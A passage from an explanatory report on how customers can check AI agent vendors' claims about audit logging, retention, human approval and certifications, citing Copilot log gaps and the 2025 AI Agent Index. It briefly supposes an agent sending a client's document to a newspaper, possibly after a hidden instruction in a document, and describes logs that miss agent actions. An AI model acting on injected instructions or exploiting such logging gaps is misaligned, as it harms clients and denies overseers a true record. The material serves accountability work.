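Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous users and switched off the logging of their conversations without either change appearing in the audit log. Knowles recommends searching the sign-in logs for the affected weeks. Those logs can show who used Copilot Studio, but not which settings they changed.

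Microsoft rated this gap "important" too and fixed it by early October 2025. Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of entry then appeared, but when it tested again in November, two of them were missing. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem, while Datadog still could not get those two entries to appear consistently. A customer should therefore repeat its tests regularly, because entries that appear after a fix can later go missing.

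Both cases concern Microsoft, so they do not show how common such gaps are at other vendors. Microsoft's customers can search their own audit logs and compare them with a public list of expected entries. If a vendor offered neither searchable logs nor such a list, a similar gap would be much harder to find.

### Saving evidence before a dispute

Datadog originally reported a fifth missing entry. In November 2025, Microsoft replied that this event was being logged as intended and changed its documentation to reflect that. A customer who checked the logs against the documentation in December would have found no discrepancy unless they also had a copy from September, which could have shown them that Microsoft had changed what it said it would log.

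The law firm should therefore save the vendor's documentation on the day it signs the contract and compare it with later versions. Ordinary software can highlight changes, such as "all actions" becoming "key actions" or a retention period shrinking from a year to 90 days. The vendor may have corrected a mistake or altered the product, so a change is not an admission that the earlier text was false. Copies in a public web archive are harder to dispute than the firm's own because neither party controls the archive. Such archives often lack pages that require a login, so the firm has to save those itself.

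The customer can also act as its own witness by storing the vendor's checkpoints, which takes little more than saving two numbers a day. If the vendor does not publish checkpoints, the customer can export the log every week and keep the files. Suppose the 31 March export records an email to a newspaper and the version the vendor supplies in June does not. Somebody removed the entry in between, either improperly or because its retention period ended. The vendor might accuse the customer of altering its copy, so it is better if the vendor signs each export.

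Saved exports also solve a retention problem. Microsoft says in its documentation that it keeps audit logs for other companies' AI applications for 180 days and charges for them by usage. The EU AI Act will require logs of high-risk systems to be kept for six months, which is a few days longer.

Much of this is easier if the contract provides for it. The firm could ask for:

- a description of the log that lists its fields, the actions it covers and who writes each record
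- the right to export the log, and to share it with an auditor whom the firm appoints
- a minimum retention period, and a stop on deletion once either party reports a dispute
- prompt notice if the vendor discovers that the log was incomplete
- permission to run harmless tests in the firm's own account
- an agreed consequence if the vendor cannot produce a record.

The term about incomplete logs would have covered the Copilot case. Zhao offers a blank copy of his claim-check worksheet online, and the firm could fill one in for each claim it relies on and attach it to the contract. A small customer probably has to accept the vendor's standard terms, but it can still compare vendors by the logs and retention periods in their terms.

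### What certificates cover

Vendors often answer questions about their agents with a compliance report or certificate. A SOC 2 report contains an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls over areas such as security, availability and privacy. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, including responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. AIUC-1 is a newer standard written for AI agents.

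| Document | What it covers | What it leaves open about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Whether the controls were suitably designed on one date | Whether they worked |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the controls were suitably designed and worked during a stated period | Anything outside the listed controls, the tested samples and the period |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the organisation's management system meets the standard | What a particular agent did |
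| AIUC-1 certificate | Whether an agent meets the standard's requirements | Whether the log contains every action, unless the assessor compared it with another record |

None of these documents would normally show whether a person approved every external email in March. A Type II report could come close if the vendor listed that approval as a control and the accountant tested it against records from the mail gateway. To find out, the firm has to read the list of controls and the tests, which are usually not on the vendor's website.

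Brian Kuan, whose halo-record package produces tamper-evident logs, told Help Net Security that AIUC-1 now requires tamper-evident logging while an agent runs. He has a commercial interest in such a requirement.

A report's reliability also depends on the work behind it. In 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an information security standard. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats the accusations as unproven, and Delve disputes parts of them, so they are not evidence that any particular report is false. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends that customers reading any SOC 2 report ask which systems it covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since, and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. If dozens of companies all report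 no incidents, that is a reason to look more closely.

The question about changes is especially important for an agent because a vendor may replace the model or add a tool several times during the period one report covers. Each change can affect what the agent does and what the harness logs.

### What developers disclose

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of them on safety and evaluation. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56 percent. The share was highest for business platforms for building agents, at 66 percent, followed by agents that operate a web browser, at 60 percent, and chat applications, at 44 percent.

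Compliance documents were much more common than published safety tests of the agents. Of the 30 agents, 25 had a documented compliance standard, but only five had published results from internal safety tests, and only seven had any information about testing by third parties. Only four had a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks) that covered the agent and not just the underlying model. For example, HubSpot lists several compliance certifications for its Breeze agents and says that an outside company tried to break into the system, but it does not publish the method or results.

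Customers may not even know from the documentation whether they will have a usable log. Ten agents showed users a detailed trace of their actions. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. For many of the business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not determine whether customers can monitor individual runs.

The Index measures disclosure, not safety. A blank entry means that the researchers found no public information, but the developer may have run tests without publishing them. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The researchers did not test the agents, and some products will have changed since the end of 2025. A customer can use the blank entries as a list of questions for the vendor, but a blank entry does not contradict anything the vendor has said.

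### What each outside party can reach

A customer has the most to work with, but the same incident may also concern a journalist and the client whose document went astray.

| Outside party | Usually within reach | Usually out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Logs from its own systems, exports of the vendor's log, tests in its account, contract terms, full compliance reports | The vendor's internal logs, settings and code |
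| Researcher or journalist | Public and archived documents, published code, tests in an account of their own, records that a customer agrees to share | Logs of other customers' agents, unless someone shares them |
| Injured third party | The email or other effect itself, logs from their own systems, records that the law entitles them to | The agent's log and approvals, until the operator or a court releases them |

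A researcher with an account can do much of what a customer can, and Korman and Knowles both made their discoveries this way. Such tests can disprove a general statement about the product, but they cannot show what an agent did in someone else's account. A journalist investigating the newspaper email would need the law firm's records, the newspaper's copy of the message or a source inside one of the companies.

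The injured client may also not know that an agent was involved. In the Index, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of telling users or third parties that they are AI. Website owners may also have trouble recognising agents. Six agents identified themselves much like an ordinary Chrome browser, while seven had published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could use to recognise them. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so a website could prove from its own records that a request came from that agent.

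If notice of an incident comes late, the relevant logs may already have been deleted. In the Australian government portal case, Infosecurity Magazine's dates for the agent's access and the notice to the agency are 84 days apart. If logs were kept for 90 days, the agency would have had six days to save the relevant entries.

A client who suspects that an agent sent out her document should immediately ask the firm and the vendor in writing to preserve their logs, before she knows which ones matter. She should also keep the message or ask its recipient to keep it, because its technical header records the time and the servers it passed through. In the EU, she can request the personal data that the firm holds about her, though exceptions may apply to a law firm's files. In a lawsuit, a court may order the firm to hand over more. Office 365 for IT Pros points out that a record that an AI assistant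 opened certain files can lead the other side to demand those files.

### Whether only deep access is good enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside checks of AI models cannot replace an audit with extensive access. An auditor who can only send requests and read the answers may miss problems that would be apparent from the model's internal workings or the developer's documentation and test results.

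*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies a similar argument to incidents. An agent's email to a newspaper could result from a hidden instruction in a document, an ambiguous request from a lawyer or an error in the harness, and the delivered message might look the same in each case. To find the cause, investigators need the agent's activity log, documentation of the system and information about its tools. The paper recommends that developers and operators keep this material and give it to investigators on request. Public incident databases rarely contain it, because companies report to them voluntarily and much of the material is sensitive.

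This argument is convincing for explaining an incident or confirming that a vendor's controls work. Even if the log had contained all 200 of the firm's test actions, they could not have supported a claim about every action in every account. A vendor that cites its customers' successful tests as proof of complete logging would be claiming too much.

An outsider needs far less access to refute a claim than to confirm it, since one exception can be enough. Korman had no access to Microsoft's code or internal logs, but he knew that Copilot had summarised a file and could see that the audit log did not mention it. This showed that the log was incomplete and led Microsoft to change its software.

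Some vendor claims are easier for an outsider to check than others. To refute "every action is logged", a customer needs the log and proof of one action missing from it. To refute "a person approves every external email", the customer also needs a complete record of approvals, which the vendor may hold. To check "our staff monitor the agent around the clock", the customer would need access to the vendor's alerts and staffing records, because such monitoring leaves almost no trace in the customer's own systems.

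Partial checks can also help an outsider obtain deeper access. OpenAI gave METR's investigators far more transcripts after a sample of 100 messages exposed gaps in the first set. A customer who can name three missing entries, with times and file names, has a stronger case for demanding the vendor's internal log than one who only says that entries might be missing.
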